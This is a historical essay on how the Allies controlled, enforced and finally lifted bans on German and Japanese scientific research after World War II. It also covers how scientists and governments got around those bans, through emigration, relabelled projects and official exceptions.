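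The British were also quicker to let German science reorganise. Karl Winnacker, who became head of the chemical company Hoechst, recalled that they gave permission to refound scientific societies fastest and most generously. All six universities in their zone had reopened by mid-December 1945. The British were also known for being lenient with former Nazis, and Hall reports that many Germans with dubious pasts moved to the British zone to avoid harsher treatment, especially from the Americans. Some British officials still thought their own side too severe, including Bertie Blount, the chemist who directed the Research Branch. He accused colleagues in the Intelligence Division of driving able people "into the ranks of our enemies" by their zeal against Nazis.

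O'Reagan writes that French officials doubted that anyone could suppress German science beyond the first years after the war, and never seriously aimed to destroy it. General Lucius Clay, the American military governor from 1947, interpreted Law No. 25 more strictly than the British did.

It is hard to establish how often any of the four powers punished a scientist under the law, let alone imposed the death penalty. Hall describes arrests, confiscations, dismissals and periods of detention in the British zone, but no trial for forbidden research. He writes about policy, so he may have left out minor cases in the military courts. He would probably have mentioned a long prison sentence for a well-known scientist, though, because British officials were trying hard to keep such people on their side.

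### From the Kaiser Wilhelm Society to the Max Planck Society

The zones differed most visibly over the Kaiser Wilhelm Society. Its president, Albert Vögler, had died. On 24 July 1945 the physicist Max Planck, a former president who was then in Göttingen, told the institute directors that he was taking over temporarily. Oexle adds that Planck asked them to accept Otto Hahn as the next president, although the British were then holding Hahn in England.

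Göttingen was in the British zone, and the society's displaced head office survived there because the British tolerated it. Stamm-Kuhlmann recounts that the society could not keep the emperor's name, even with the support of British scientists. Sir Henry Dale, a British Nobel laureate in medicine, suggested naming a successor after Planck. The successor's founders held their first meeting, for the British zone alone, on 11 September 1946.

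Clay objected to the central administration that Hahn and his colleague Ernst Telschow wanted to keep, because he thought it concentrated too much power. He did not object to research in the individual institutes. The Potsdam conference had made decentralisation an aim of the occupation, and Clay took that seriously. Ten German Nobel laureates sent him a telegram supporting the society, but no foreign scientific body joined them.

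In a letter of 24 April 1947 Clay assured Hahn that he did not mean to outlaw German research. He called the search for scientific truth "the undeniable right of all peoples" and encouraged German scientists to publish and to exchange views with colleagues abroad. A Max Planck Society covering the British and American zones was founded on 26 February 1948, and by 1949 it could speak for the whole of West Germany.

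Stamm-Kuhlmann finds Clay's letter too idealistic because it divided science into honest truth-seeking and the schemes of a few villains. In 1945, a more sober British official had pointed out that former weapons scientists could stay in practice by working on peaceful inventions and return to weapons as soon as the Allies left. He wanted to bar them all from scientific work of any kind, which Law No. 25 did not do.

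Abolishing the Kaiser Wilhelm Society achieved little as a security measure. Hahn became president of the new society, and Werner Heisenberg, who had worked on Germany's wartime uranium project, directed its physics institute. According to Hall, the occupiers also left the old society largely to denazify itself. Abolishing the institution would have removed its research capability only if the Allies had also dispersed its staff, which neither the British nor the Americans wanted by 1947.

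### The Electrotechnical Laboratory in Tokyo

The Electrotechnical Laboratory, which belonged to the Japanese Ministry of Communications, was a much larger organisation to control than Schunack's workshop. The Japanese government wrote to headquarters about it on 8 December 1945, and sixteen days later headquarters allowed it to operate on condition that it reported every month and did no work in television or five other fields. In January 1946 headquarters added radio and radar navigation aids to the prohibited fields.

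These bans lasted about seven months. SCAP (1946) withdrew them on 25 July 1946 in SCAPIN-1084. An officer explained in an accompanying memorandum that the bans had stopped the laboratory from continuing many projects unrelated to weapons. Headquarters no longer saw a need for a special list because the general policy now permitted research that was not warlike. The laboratory's engineers could return to work on television under that policy.

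Under Directive No. 3 of September 1945, every laboratory in Japan had to report monthly, and the American Eighth Army was later told to check laboratories monthly. By March 1946 staff sections at headquarters agreed that monthly reports were of little value and created needless paperwork. Staff set out a new arrangement in the memorandum to SCAP's SCAPIN-984. It assigned each laboratory to the section with the greatest interest in it, such as public health, natural resources or civil communications. That section could approve or restrict a project on the basis of the laboratory's report, a visit or both. Its own staff or soldiers from the 5250th Technical Intelligence Company made the visits. The Economic and Scientific Section kept the records and passed decisions to the Japanese government.

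Over four years the reporting rules became steadily lighter.

| Instruction | Reports due | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| SCAPIN-47, September 1945 | Monthly | Laboratories report current projects and results |
| SCAPIN-984, May 1946 | Twice a year | Laboratories also list planned projects; clinical diagnostic laboratories are exempt |
| SCAPIN-1203, September 1946 | Twice a year | Laboratories use a standard form, and filing it lets them begin the planned work |
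| SCAPIN-47/1, May 1949 | Once a year | Reports follow the Japanese fiscal year, in three copies instead of five |

The form that SCAP (1946) attached to SCAPIN-1203 covered much more than research topics. A director had to list staff gained and lost since the last report, equipment and floor space acquired or disposed of, money spent, and the source and purpose of every grant. For each abandoned project, he had to give the results so far and the reason for stopping. The head of the parent body (a university president, a company officer or a minister) then countersigned. To hide a large project, a director would have had to falsify the staffing, accounts and inventory consistently and persuade a superior to sign. A small project that used existing staff and equipment would have been easy to leave out.

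In Japan, filing the form was enough to authorise the work, and headquarters would send a specific instruction afterwards if it objected to a project. Schunack, in Germany, had to wait for written permission before he improved a television set. Under the Japanese system, an overworked office in Tokyo could not delay harmless research by not replying, but a dangerous project could continue until somebody read the report.

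In May 1949 headquarters staff justified the change to annual reports by citing the "excellent cooperation" of Japanese scientists over the previous three years. That reasoning was partly circular, since much of what headquarters knew about cooperation came from the scientists' own reports. The change also left a fifteen-month gap, because laboratories had owed a report by February 1949 and the new schedule in SCAP's SCAPIN-47/1 made the next one due in May 1950. By then officials evidently saw little to fear from Japanese laboratories, and the reports were becoming a formality.

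### The destruction of the cyclotrons

The most drastic act of enforcement in either country came early in the occupation of Japan. Headquarters had told troops in September 1945 to destroy enemy arms, warships and military installations. According to Low (2006), in *Accelerators and politics in postwar Japan*, the instructions exempted equipment suitable for peacetime civilian use and new devices that the Americans wanted to study. A cyclotron would seem to qualify for either exemption. Yoshio Nishina wanted to use his for biology, medicine, chemistry and metallurgy, and his October permit required only that he follow Directive No. 3.

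The Joint Chiefs' order of 31 October, which banned atomic research, also told the army to seize all related facilities and detain the people involved. Headquarters then asked the War Department whether Nishina could still run his machine. Tanaka recounts that the department replied on 10 November with an order to destroy the cyclotrons at Osaka, at Kyoto and at Riken, Nishina's institute in Tokyo. Low concludes that Nishina's request prompted the destruction. If so, he lost his machines because he had followed the rules and asked first, which would discourage the honesty that a control system needs from researchers.

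On 20 November Thomas Smith, an American naval officer who spoke Japanese, visited Kyoto University with two colleagues. The physicist in charge, Bunsaku Arakatsu, proudly showed him the cyclotron. Smith told him they had orders to destroy it, and Arakatsu protested in vain that it had no military use. On the morning of 24 November army engineers began dismantling the machines in all three cities at once. They destroyed four, two of them at Riken, and dumped the remains in the sea. Some reports gave the number as five, because soldiers at Osaka had mistaken another piece of equipment for a cyclotron.

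MacArthur's headquarters quickly denied responsibility, announcing on 28 November that a higher authority had specifically ordered the destruction, according to the Nelson Evening Mail's *Destruction of Cyclotrons* (1945), a New Zealand newspaper report. Low traces the order to the office of General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the atomic bomb programme. Groves had asked a staff member to "secure" the cyclotrons, and someone apparently took this to mean destroying them. The request went to the office of Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, and from there to MacArthur. The misunderstanding is plausible, but it does not explain why nobody else who handled the order questioned it. Two American missions had already reported in September that Japan's wartime atomic research had not come close to a bomb.

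Scientists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, a main Manhattan Project site, called the destruction "wanton and stupid" and a crime against mankind. Time magazine reported that they compared it to the German burning of the Louvain library in 1914 and 1940, and said that men who could not tell a research machine from a 16-inch gun should not hold authority. Karl Compton, who had helped to lead one of the September missions, wrote to Patterson on 5 December that the act was utterly stupid and had badly damaged civilian trust in the army. Ten days later Patterson apologised and explained that it had resulted from a mistaken order.

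Australia protested on 27 November for a different reason. It wanted Japanese scientific and industrial equipment preserved until the Allies had settled how to divide reparations. Acheson replied for the Secretary of State in *The Secretary of State to the Australian Minister (Eggleston)*, agreeing with that principle and promising to look into the matter. In January 1946 the State Department admitted that the War Department had given the order without "the thorough consideration which the subject deserved", and expressed regret. Australia's concern was reparations rather than the freedom of Japanese physicists, and later that year it led the opposition to letting them do any nuclear research. Britain went further in March 1946 and proposed that the Allies stop destroying research equipment and interfering with research in Japan until they had surveyed Japanese science and decided what security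 required.

The protests changed how the Americans enforced the ban. On 15 December the Joint Chiefs released the detained researchers and let scientists back into their laboratories. They kept the ban on atomic research, but ordered regular physical checks on the scientists and on every place where they might do such work. Headquarters also recruited two physicists, Harry Kelly and Gerald Fox, who could understand what they were inspecting. Neither had worked on the Manhattan Project, so they had no bomb secrets to let slip.

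The Electrotechnical Laboratory had to stop projects in its forbidden fields, and headquarters also held back research on the victims of the atomic bombs. Low therefore goes too far in calling the cyclotrons the only case in which headquarters' objections ended a research programme, on the grounds that other Japanese scientists avoided anything that might break the rules. Mizukawa (2024) writes in *Documenting Hiroshima of 1945* that on 30 November 1945 American officials told a Japanese task force studying the bomb damage that all further work would need permission and that it must stop printing its papers for the time being. Masao Tsuzuki, a professor of medicine, objected that survivors were still dying and that the findings might help to treat them. He won provisional approval for field surveys between February and August 1946, but the researchers' collected papers did not appear until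 1953, after the occupation had ended. The restriction seems to have had little to do with disarming Japan and fits better with the Americans' strict censorship of news about the bombs.

### Which controls worked

Written reports were the cheapest control and covered the most laboratories. The occupiers learned from them where the scientists were, what equipment they had and who paid them. Reports were probably good at exposing large projects, but they could not reveal a small one that a director wanted to hide. These accounts include no case of a Japanese or German laboratory being caught filing a false report, perhaps because directors were honest or perhaps because officials seldom checked.

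Inspection should have filled that gap, but at first it did not do so in atomic research, the field the Americans feared most. In February 1946 Major Russell Fisher, a nuclear physicist on the staff of the Economic and Scientific Section, reported that headquarters had still not carried out the Joint Chiefs' December order on atomic research, and he proposed a special unit to do it. General William Marquat, who headed the section, agreed in March that the matter was urgent, partly because he expected Congress and the American public to accuse headquarters of laxity. Inspections are also of little use when the inspectors do not know the subject, as happened when soldiers mistook ordinary equipment for a cyclotron.

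Controlling equipment was the one method that did not depend on the scientists' cooperation, but the Americans chose the wrong equipment. They dumped Japan's cyclotrons in the sea and left several other particle accelerators in place: Van de Graaff generators at three universities and a Cockcroft-Walton machine at Kyoto. Both types use high voltages to speed up particles for nuclear experiments. The December order to seize uranium and thorium was a better choice, because nobody can build a bomb without such material, and taking it would have done much less harm to biology and medicine than destroying the cyclotrons did.

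In Germany the Allies used equipment control on a larger scale. Under British policy, officials could remove the general-purpose plant from a military factory or laboratory and destroy the buildings, offer the plant as reparations, or convert it to civilian use. They usually chose reparations, which weakened German military capacity while leaving the economy partly intact. The policy was unpopular, and Hall reports that Germans responded with go-slows and sometimes with organised resistance and sabotage. Removing machinery from a hostile workforce took troops and political will, and the British had less of both each year.

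Some British officials preferred to control research by paying for it. In November 1946 D. A. Johnston, secretary of the Scientific Committee for Germany, supported a plan for British government departments and companies to place research contracts with German firms. He thought this would help to "keep German scientific activity out of subversive channels" and improve scientists' morale. Such contracts also give customers good reason to ask what a laboratory is doing and its director good reason to tell them.

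## How researchers and governments got around the bans

People got around research bans in four main ways: they worked on something the rule did not mention, gave forbidden work a harmless name, moved somewhere the rule did not apply, or got an exemption from a government responsible for enforcing it. Few of the known evasions involved a laboratory director hiding forbidden work, which is what Allied officials designed their reports and inspections to catch. Emigration and official exemptions did far more to spread German weapons expertise than loopholes and false names did. Emigration and exemptions also tended to go together, because the occupying powers were the main employers of the scientists who left.

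### Rockets and the Treaty of Versailles

The Treaty of Versailles limited the size of Germany's army and the calibre of its guns, but it did not mention rockets, which had little military value in 1919. Dornberger (1963), who led the army's rocket group from 1931, wrote that Colonel Karl Becker's research department began studying rockets as a way to carry explosives in the autumn of 1929, and found more fiction than fact. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, Becker knew that the treaty did not cover rockets, and he had his staff approach amateur rocket societies for ideas.

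Historians and veterans of the programme often explain it as a scheme to get round the treaty, which did not mention rockets. But RussianSpaceWeb, a site on the history of spaceflight, points out that the army still kept its rocket work secret. The treaty may have restricted rockets after all. Article 168 allowed Germany to make munitions and war material only in factories that the Allies had approved, and required it to close any other establishment that designed them. A rocket carrying explosives would very likely have counted as munitions or war material, so the army had good reason to keep quiet. It also ran little risk of discovery, since the Allied inspectors had left Germany in 1927.

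The loophole let the army start work on rockets early, but did not give it a weapon. In December 1934 a team under Wernher von Braun, a young engineer from one of the amateur societies, launched two small A-2 rockets, which rose a little over two kilometres. Weapons and Warfare reports that when the army asked about the rockets' potential as weapons, von Braun said conventional artillery could do as much. Hitler repudiated the treaty three months after the launches. The much larger V-2 did not fly successfully until October 1942, according to Neufeld's *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943*. Most of the development and nearly all of the spending therefore came after Germany had stopped recognising any limit.

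The Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having tanks, military aircraft and poison gas, so the German army worked on them abroad. The Soviet Union, which had no part in the peace settlement, let German pilots train at Lipetsk from 1925. By the end of the decade the Germans were also testing gas at a site on the Volga and training tank crews near Kazan. In return, Soviet officers learned from German instructors and equipment. The arrangement ended in 1933, after Hitler came to power, but it left Germany with trained crews and tested designs when the country began to rearm openly.

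Law No. 25 named rockets and banned military research in general, which closed the loophole the rocket engineers had used. But the law applied only in Germany, so it could not stop another government from offering German engineers work abroad.

### Forbidden work under another name

In the late 1920s, Krupp, Rheinmetall and Daimler-Benz built prototype tanks that the German army tested near Kazan under the official names "light tractor" and "large tractor". Von Braun's 1934 doctoral thesis likewise described his rocket work as "combustion experiments", according to Weapons and Warfare. Such names can hide a project from someone reading a budget or a list of theses, but not from an inspector who sees the tank itself.

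Law No. 25 gave laboratories a strong reason to report applied projects as fundamental ones, but well-documented cases of German laboratories doing so are hard to find. Some directors may have done so undetected, but relabelling was little use to anyone who wanted to develop rockets, jet engines or aircraft, which needed test stands and large wind tunnels that a laboratory could not disguise on paper.

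In chemistry, research described as harmless could really have a harmless purpose. After the war Gerhard Schrader, whose search for insecticides had led him to the first German nerve agent, went back to insecticides at Bayer. The company sold parathion, a compound he had made during the war, which kills insects in much the same way as nerve agents kill people. There is no sign that Schrader was hiding weapons research, and the Allies had no reason to stop a company from protecting crops, but the work kept up skills that a nerve-agent programme would need. In Britain in the early 1950s, chemists at the company ICI, who were not looking for a weapon, found an insecticide so toxic that the government's laboratory at Porton Down took it up. It led to a new family of nerve agents.

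Governments also misled the researchers themselves about the purpose of their work. Soviet officials recruiting rocket engineers in eastern Germany told them their skills would be used to build rockets that carried post or flew into space, according to *Serving Two Dictators*, Mick's study of German specialists in the Soviet Union. Werner Albring, an aerodynamics expert on the team, recalled recognising "with great uneasiness" that the work was entirely military. By then he felt it was too late to back out, and he belonged to a close group of engineers who loved what they were doing. Because he had been misled, he did not have to decide whether to work on weapons for a former enemy until he had already joined.

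### How many scientists left for the Allied countries

The Allies banned Germans from emigrating after the war and gave exit permits only in exceptional cases, following a political check (Meding 2022, *German Emigration to Argentina and the Illegal Brain Drain to the Plate*). A scientist who wanted to leave legally needed an Allied government to arrange it, and the Allied governments were competing to do so.

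The largest western scheme for recruiting German specialists was the American Project Paperclip. *Physicists as reparations?* (Hagmann, 2023) describes its two aims as "exploitation", which meant using a specialist's knowledge, and "denial", which meant keeping that knowledge from the Soviet Union and other countries. The programme began in July 1945 with the stated purpose of shortening the war against Japan. *British Exploitation of German Science and Technology from War to Post-War, 1943-1948* (Hall, 2016) found that British officials agreed to it on condition that they could share the results, but privately doubted that any research could be useful before Japan was beaten. Japan surrendered in August, but the recruiting continued into the 1960s under several names.

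The best available figures show how unequal the four programmes were.

| Recruiting country | Specialists recruited or taken | Share of some 2,500 German aeronautical specialists, within two years of the war |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 3,000, from 1945 to 1947 | 25% |
| United States | 642, from May 1945 to December 1952 | 12% |
| France | No comparable total | 8% |
| Britain | 33 under contract by October 1946 | 1% |

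The Soviet total comes from Mick and the American one from Hagmann, who notes that it includes some people who were neither German nor Austrian. Hall gives the British figure and the aeronautical shares, which he takes from the journalist Tom Bower and are best treated as rough. If the shares are about right, a little over half of Germany's aeronautical specialists stayed in the country, where the ban applied to them, and a little under half went to work for one of the governments that had imposed it.

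Most of the German specialists who went to the Soviet Union did not choose to go. On 13 September 1946 the Soviet government ordered the removal of equipment from German military plants, and shortly before the operation began its security officials received a list of 2,200 specialists to deport, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *German A-4 team in Moscow*. On the night of 21 to 22 October soldiers took about 2,300 specialists and their families to waiting trains. Most of the specialists already worked in Soviet-run laboratories in eastern Germany, and some would have accepted a temporary move, but they regarded the deportation as a breach of contract.

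The United States usually relied on contracts and the prospect of a career to recruit German scientists. Britain did too, but it could not match American pay and had a severe housing shortage. After May 1947 British companies could hire German specialists, but only once the specialists had spent six months on a government contract. Some German scientists were afraid to live among the French, so the French authorities let them stay on the German bank of the Rhine and ferried them across each day to laboratories in France. France also sent its own students to train at German institutes, so that know-how could leave Germany without any German moving (Cassidy 2019, *Technological reparations in the aftermath of World War II*).

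It is hard to say how much of this movement the research bans caused. They put people out of work, but so did bombing, the collapse of the German state and the dismissal of former Nazis, and food was scarce for everyone. The physicist Heinz Barwich said he went to the Soviet Union because he had three small children, a fourth on the way and no job. A ban probably makes researchers easier to recruit, but in the German case we cannot separate that effect from the effects of losing the war.

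### Work for Argentina, India, Spain, Egypt and Brazil

Many specialists whom the Allies had not chosen were still available, including people who had lost their posts because of their politics or because the occupiers had banned their work. Argentina recruited heavily among them. President Juan Perón wanted German engineers to modernise the country's industry and armed forces, and told Argentine consulates in Europe to overlook missing travel documents. This broke Argentina's 1945 agreement not to admit citizens of the defeated Axis countries without Allied approval.

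The best-documented case is Kurt Tank, the chief designer at the aircraft company Focke-Wulf. He travelled to Argentina through Denmark in 1947 with drawings for a jet fighter, and persuaded Perón to pay for his old team. One of its members, Hans-Gerd Eyting, told Meding in an interview that he met a Croatian smuggler at a bar in Munich in June 1948. The smuggler had bribed American soldiers, who drove the group through the checkpoints into Austria in jeeps. Eyting received Red Cross papers in the name of Antonio Kohav, a Croatian refugee, and stayed in a monastery in Rome before flying to Argentina. Another route ran through Copenhagen, where the Argentine consul gave several dozen German scientists false Argentine passports over about six months. It closed when Danish officials noticed that the passports had no Danish entry stamps.

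Much of Meding's account rests on the memories of people who made the journey, since the Argentine offices that organized it worked in secret and left few open records. The aircraft are better evidence of the leakage. In 1950 Tank's team flew the Pulqui II, a swept-wing jet fighter that Law No. 25 would have forbidden them to develop in Germany. Argentina never put it into regular production, and after Perón fell in 1955 Tank went to India, where he designed the HF-24 Marut, which first flew in 1961 and served in the Indian Air Force for more than twenty years.

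The occupiers sometimes approved of such moves. In May 1947 the British Foreign Office was willing to let Tank work for the Swedish Air Force if Britain did not need him and he was not on the list of people to keep from the Soviets. British officials thought the aircraft designer Willy Messerschmitt too great a security risk to employ in Britain, yet by September 1949 he had permission to go to India to help set up an aircraft industry. He ended up in Spain, where his team designed a jet trainer and began a supersonic fighter. Egypt took over the fighter in 1960. Ferdinand Brandner, an Austrian who had spent years developing aircraft engines in the Soviet Union after the deportation, developed its Egyptian engine. Egypt also hired German rocket engineers. Neither its rockets nor the fighter became an effective weapon, but by then people who had learned their trade under Hitler were spreading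 it to countries that had played no part in the occupation.

Brazil tried to buy the equipment instead of hiring the scientists. In 1953 Admiral Álvaro Alberto, who headed the country's research council, ordered three gas centrifuges for separating uranium isotopes from a group in West Germany that included Wilhelm Groth, a chemist who had worked on the technique during the war. Allied officials seized the machines in 1954, before they left the country, and Brazil received them only after the occupation formally ended in 1955. The machines were experimental and did not lead to an enrichment plant. Stopping a shipment of hardware was much easier than stopping an engineer with a false passport, but the Allies could only delay the delivery because their power to intervene was about to expire.

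### Exceptions the occupiers made for themselves

Rockets were among the Allies' main reasons for controlling German research, but Germans kept working on them for the Allies, in Germany, for more than a year after the surrender. In 1945 the British assembled about 500 German personnel at Cuxhaven for Operation Backfire, in which they reassembled and fired captured V-2s. The Americans showed little interest in the tests but wanted 26 of the 79 scientists taking part, and got 14.

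Rocket research went further in the Soviet zone. Helmut Gröttrup, who had worked on the V-2, led a German team there that was meant to develop the rocket as well as reconstruct it. Mick writes that in 1946 the team had better working conditions than von Braun's group in America, and that Gröttrup had more influence over his work than von Braun had over his. The Soviet Union had helped to pass Law No. 25 that April, but until the deportations in October its laboratories in Germany were doing applied research that the law banned outright.

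The other powers also made exceptions. French officials argued that the Potsdam decisions did not bind them because they had not been invited to the conference. They also took Otto Ambros, an IG Farben chemist who bore much of the responsibility for developing nerve gas, while he was on his way to face war crimes charges, and put him to work at a chemical plant in Ludwigshafen. The Americans got him back only after strong protests. Edelstein wrote that some recruits in the American zone passed through the German-run denazification courts with "a broad wink at the judges" from the Allied authorities. Konrad Ziegler, who had worked on fuses for bombs and shells, left for the United States in 1947 while his case was still open. The court eventually dropped the case because he was absent, and he became an American citizen and a senior scientist in the US Army.

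Western officials also misled their Soviet allies. At Potsdam, Stalin complained that British and American forces had removed equipment and people from areas that were about to become part of the Soviet zone. Truman replied that the American army had taken no people. An American investigation two months later found the complaint justified and, if anything, understated. According to a British report from August 1946, the British had evacuated about 250 experts and family members and the Americans nearly 2,000. The Soviets had also already recruited most of the scientists at several institutes in a part of Berlin they were due to hand over to the West, partly by offering them lard.

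These exceptions probably weakened the bans more than hidden German laboratories did. The evidence is uneven, because government programmes leave files and a well-hidden laboratory may leave nothing. But researchers have searched the archives for decades, and many of the engineers wrote memoirs, without revealing a secret German rocket or aircraft project of any size during the occupation. Such a project would have been hard to run. Rockets were expensive and had no commercial use, as Mick points out, so only a government would pay for them, and Germany had no government of its own until 1949. The victors had money, test sites and the power to keep inspectors away from their own projects.

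The exceptions also gave every power a reason to make more. By August 1946 a British intelligence officer thought the Allies might as well admit that they were in "a completely open race" for German talent. A government that turned a specialist away on principle had to assume that a rival would hire him, which made enforcing the rules look naive. The Americans also lost some authority by making exceptions. Hall found that the State Department hesitated to bring over civilian specialists partly because it was trying to discourage Latin American countries from hiring Germans and expected them to call it hypocritical. Argentina hired Germans despite the State Department's efforts.

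How much these exceptions mattered depends on what the bans were for. Sending rocket engineers to Texas or to an island in a Russian lake served the goal of preventing German rearmament quite well, but it worked against any goal of reducing the number of people in the world who could build long-range missiles. Law No. 25 aimed only at German war potential, and the occupiers never agreed on the wider goal. The exceptions therefore contradicted the principle that certain research was too dangerous to do, but they fitted the narrower principle that Germans should not do it for Germany.

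The powers that took the scientists did not always benefit. According to Cassidy's review of O'Reagan's book, the book concludes that the transfer of German technology was only partly successful, because the Allies already knew much of the material and many of the scientists found that nobody needed them. In the Soviet Union, German rocket engineers lived in isolation, and their Soviet colleagues excluded them from building rockets. The Germans worked hard at first, hoping to be allowed home. Once they realised that new ideas only prolonged their stay, many stopped producing them, and some wrote so many letters of protest that they became a nuisance. Von Braun's group, which stayed together and kept control of its work, achieved far more. Employers gain little from the knowledge of scientists who move from another country unless they give them money, trust and a reason to work.

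### Why Japan's aeronautical engineers stayed

Fewer aircraft designers emigrated from Japan than from Germany, although Japan's designers were also first-rate and the occupiers banned aeronautical research more completely there. Physics Today's *From planes to trains* (2015), which reports the findings of the historian Takashi Nishiyama, says that for cultural, financial and other reasons the Japanese designers "couldn't, or wouldn't" emigrate to continue their work. Many eventually found jobs in Japanese civilian industry instead.

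If the Japanese engineers stayed because they lacked the money, languages or permission to travel, then the ban worked because they could not leave, and it might have failed if another government had helped them do so. If they preferred to stay with their families and change subjects, the ban could have held even if they had been free to leave. Physics Today does not say which reason mattered more, but the political setting favours the first. Japanese designers had no second occupation zone to move to, no foreign air force was trying to hire them, and nobody recruited the makers of the Zero fighter as Perón recruited Kurt Tank. The Allies also had less incentive to recruit them, since they believed they had little to learn from Japanese aviation by 1945.

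Japanese physicists were more mobile than the engineers. Masatoshi Koshiba and Yoichiro Nambu, who both later won the Nobel Prize, moved to the United States in the early 1950s. They worked on fundamental questions, and American universities wanted them for reasons that had little to do with the ban on atomic research, so they should not be counted as researchers who got around it. Their careers suggest that Japanese nationality was not what kept the engineers at home. Physicists had foreign colleagues who knew their papers and could invite them, whereas wartime aircraft designers had mostly worked in secret for the Japanese army and navy.

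The Americans made one notorious exception in Japan. During the war, the Japanese army's Unit 731 had developed biological weapons and killed thousands of prisoners, most of them Chinese, in experiments. In 1947 and 1948 American officials spared its leaders from prosecution in return for their data. The results reached an American weapons programme without the scientists emigrating, so a count of emigrants would miss what may be the most serious leak from occupied Japan.

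## How the bans ended and which limits replaced them

The Allies lifted their research bans because they wanted German and Japanese industry and soldiers on their side in the Cold War, which was much the same reason they had made exceptions to the bans. By the mid-1950s researchers in both countries could work on almost everything the occupiers had forbidden. Nearly all the limits that replaced the bans concern weapons rather than research.

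### Germany, 1949 to 1955

When the western powers allowed a West German state to form in 1949, their *Occupation Statute* (1949), printed in the US Federal Register, kept some subjects under their control. One was disarmament, "including related fields of scientific research". The three powers could demand information on these subjects, and could take back full authority if security required it.

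The Allies revised the Occupation Statute in March 1951. The new text, printed in a German law journal's *Dokumente zu Deutschlands Rechtslage* (1951), let West Germany conduct its own foreign relations. The Allied High Commission also set conditions for giving up its powers over cartels and refugees. It set none for its powers over research, and the research clause did not change.

A month later the three powers agreed on new industrial controls, set out in the *Agreement concerning Industrial Controls* (UK Treaty Series, 1951). Limits on the capacity of industries such as steel and shipbuilding would last until January 1953 or a peace settlement, whichever came first, and the governments would then decide what should follow. Outright prohibitions would last until the peace settlement. The prohibited list still included all aircraft, as well as drawings and designs relating to research on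 war material. The agreement was stricter than Law No. 25 in a few places. For example, it lowered the threshold for hydrogen peroxide from 50 per cent concentration to 37 per cent.

The agreement handled radio valves better, because officials could measure a valve more easily than they could judge what an engineer wanted it for. Companies could freely make the types on a permitted list, none of which could exceed 50 watts of anode dissipation (roughly, the heat a valve can safely shed) or a frequency of 250 megacycles per second. The agreement banned magnetrons and klystrons, which generate the microwaves used in radar, and most cathode-ray tubes, except those for television receivers. It also banned germanium and silicon crystal rectifiers that worked at radio frequencies, which restricted part of the young semiconductor industry. Officials have to keep revising physical limits like these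 as civilian products improve. The negotiators evidently knew this, because they asked for a review of the valve rules within three months.

The Allies were relaxing the agreement to strengthen Western defence, as their instructions for carrying it out show. The Intergovernmental Study Group on Germany, a committee of the three powers, allowed the High Commission to approve some prohibited items, such as range-finders and unarmoured military vehicles, if members of the North Atlantic Treaty Organisation (NATO) ordered them. German steelmakers could exceed their quota of 11.1 million tons a year where this helped the defence effort. The committee also wanted its arrangements for other prohibited items reviewed as soon as the Allies had agreed on a German contribution to defence.

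After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, western governments feared a similar attack in divided Germany and wanted German troops. It made little sense to arm Germans while forbidding them to design radios. France, which feared a new German army, first proposed putting the soldiers into a joint European force, but its parliament rejected the plan in August 1954. In October the western governments agreed in Paris to admit West Germany to NATO, and on 5 May 1955 the occupation formally ended. Stamm-Kuhlmann describes the result as a trade in which Chancellor Konrad Adenauer obtained sovereignty in return for a West German military contribution. The Military Security Board closed, and former weapons researchers could return to many of their old projects.

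The Cold War probably influenced when the Allies relaxed the controls more than whether they did. British officials had doubted since 1945 that they could police German research for long, and cost alone might have ended the controls within a few more years.

### Did the nuclear ban end in 1955 or 1960?

Historians give two dates for the end of the German nuclear restrictions. Ritter (1994) writes in *Big Science in Germany* that the Allied bans on applied nuclear physics, applied aerodynamics and rocket propulsion ended when Germany regained sovereignty in 1955. *Fifty years of German nuclear legislation* dates the express lifting of the ban on reactors and on uranium and thorium metal to 1 January 1960, when the Atomic Energy Act came into force.

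Both dates are right, because one marks the end of Allied control and the other the repeal of the law. The treaties that restored sovereignty left most occupation law in force until German legislators repealed or amended it. The High Commission's nuclear law remained law, but the Commission no longer existed to enforce it. The federal government founded a ministry for atomic affairs in October 1955 and published a draft Atomic Energy Act in December 1956. The bill failed in 1957 because it needed a constitutional amendment, and the government could not get the two-thirds majority to pass one. Some federal states then passed their own laws.

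German scientists were working on reactors before the ban was repealed. Ritter dates the first four reactor-based research centres to 1956, and a research reactor supplied by the Americans started up at Garching, near Munich, in October 1957. So in practice the ban ended in 1955, although it remained law for four more years.

### Japan, 1950 to 1952

Japan's bans ended more abruptly. After the Korean War began, General MacArthur told the Japanese government to create a National Police Reserve of 75,000 men, which later became the Self-Defense Forces. The American army also needed Japanese factories to repair its vehicles and aircraft. In the spring of 1952 the occupation headquarters let Japanese companies make aircraft and weapons again. The San Francisco peace treaty came into force on 28 April and ended the occupation.

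The peace treaty with Japan put no limits on Japanese weapons, industry or research. Its American drafters could have followed Italy's 1947 peace treaty, which forbade Italy to possess, build or experiment with atomic weapons and guided missiles. But John Foster Dulles, who negotiated the Japanese treaty for the United States, wanted an ally and thought punitive terms would breed resentment, as they had after Versailles. Australia and New Zealand wanted Japan kept disarmed but settled for a security pact with the United States.

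The secret and partly secret rules on atomic research in Japan lapsed when the occupation ended. Occupation headquarters had never issued the total ban of 1947 as an instruction, so Japan had nothing to repeal, and in 1954 its parliament approved money for reactor research.

### The new limits compared

Each country has since had several limits of its own. The table gives the original wording of the main ones, except for the War Weapons Control Act, which appears as the German parliament amended it in 1990.

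| Limit | What it forbids | Who checks | How to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: Article 9 of the constitution, 1947 | War, and maintaining armed forces or "other war potential" | Courts, but in practice the cabinet's own lawyers | Two-thirds of each house, then a referendum |
| Germany: Article 26 of the Basic Law, 1949 | Preparing a war of aggression; making, transporting or trading weapons of war without federal permission | Federal government and courts | Two-thirds of each house |
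| Germany: Paris protocols, 1954 | Making atomic, biological or chemical weapons on German territory, and some other weapons | Western European Union's arms control agency | No procedure for the three main classes; a two-thirds vote of the Union's council for the rest |
| Japan: Atomic Energy Basic Act, 1955 | Research, development and use of atomic energy for purposes that are not peaceful | Japanese regulators and, later, international inspectors | Ordinary law |
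| Japan: three non-nuclear principles, 1967 | Possessing or making nuclear weapons, or letting them into Japan | Cabinet and parliament | A change of policy |
| Japan: space resolution, 1969 | Launching objects into space for purposes that are not peaceful | Parliament | A new resolution or law |
| Germany: War Weapons Control Act, 1961, amended 1990 | Developing, making or trading atomic, biological or chemical weapons; making other weapons of war without a licence | Licensing offices and prosecutors | Ordinary law |
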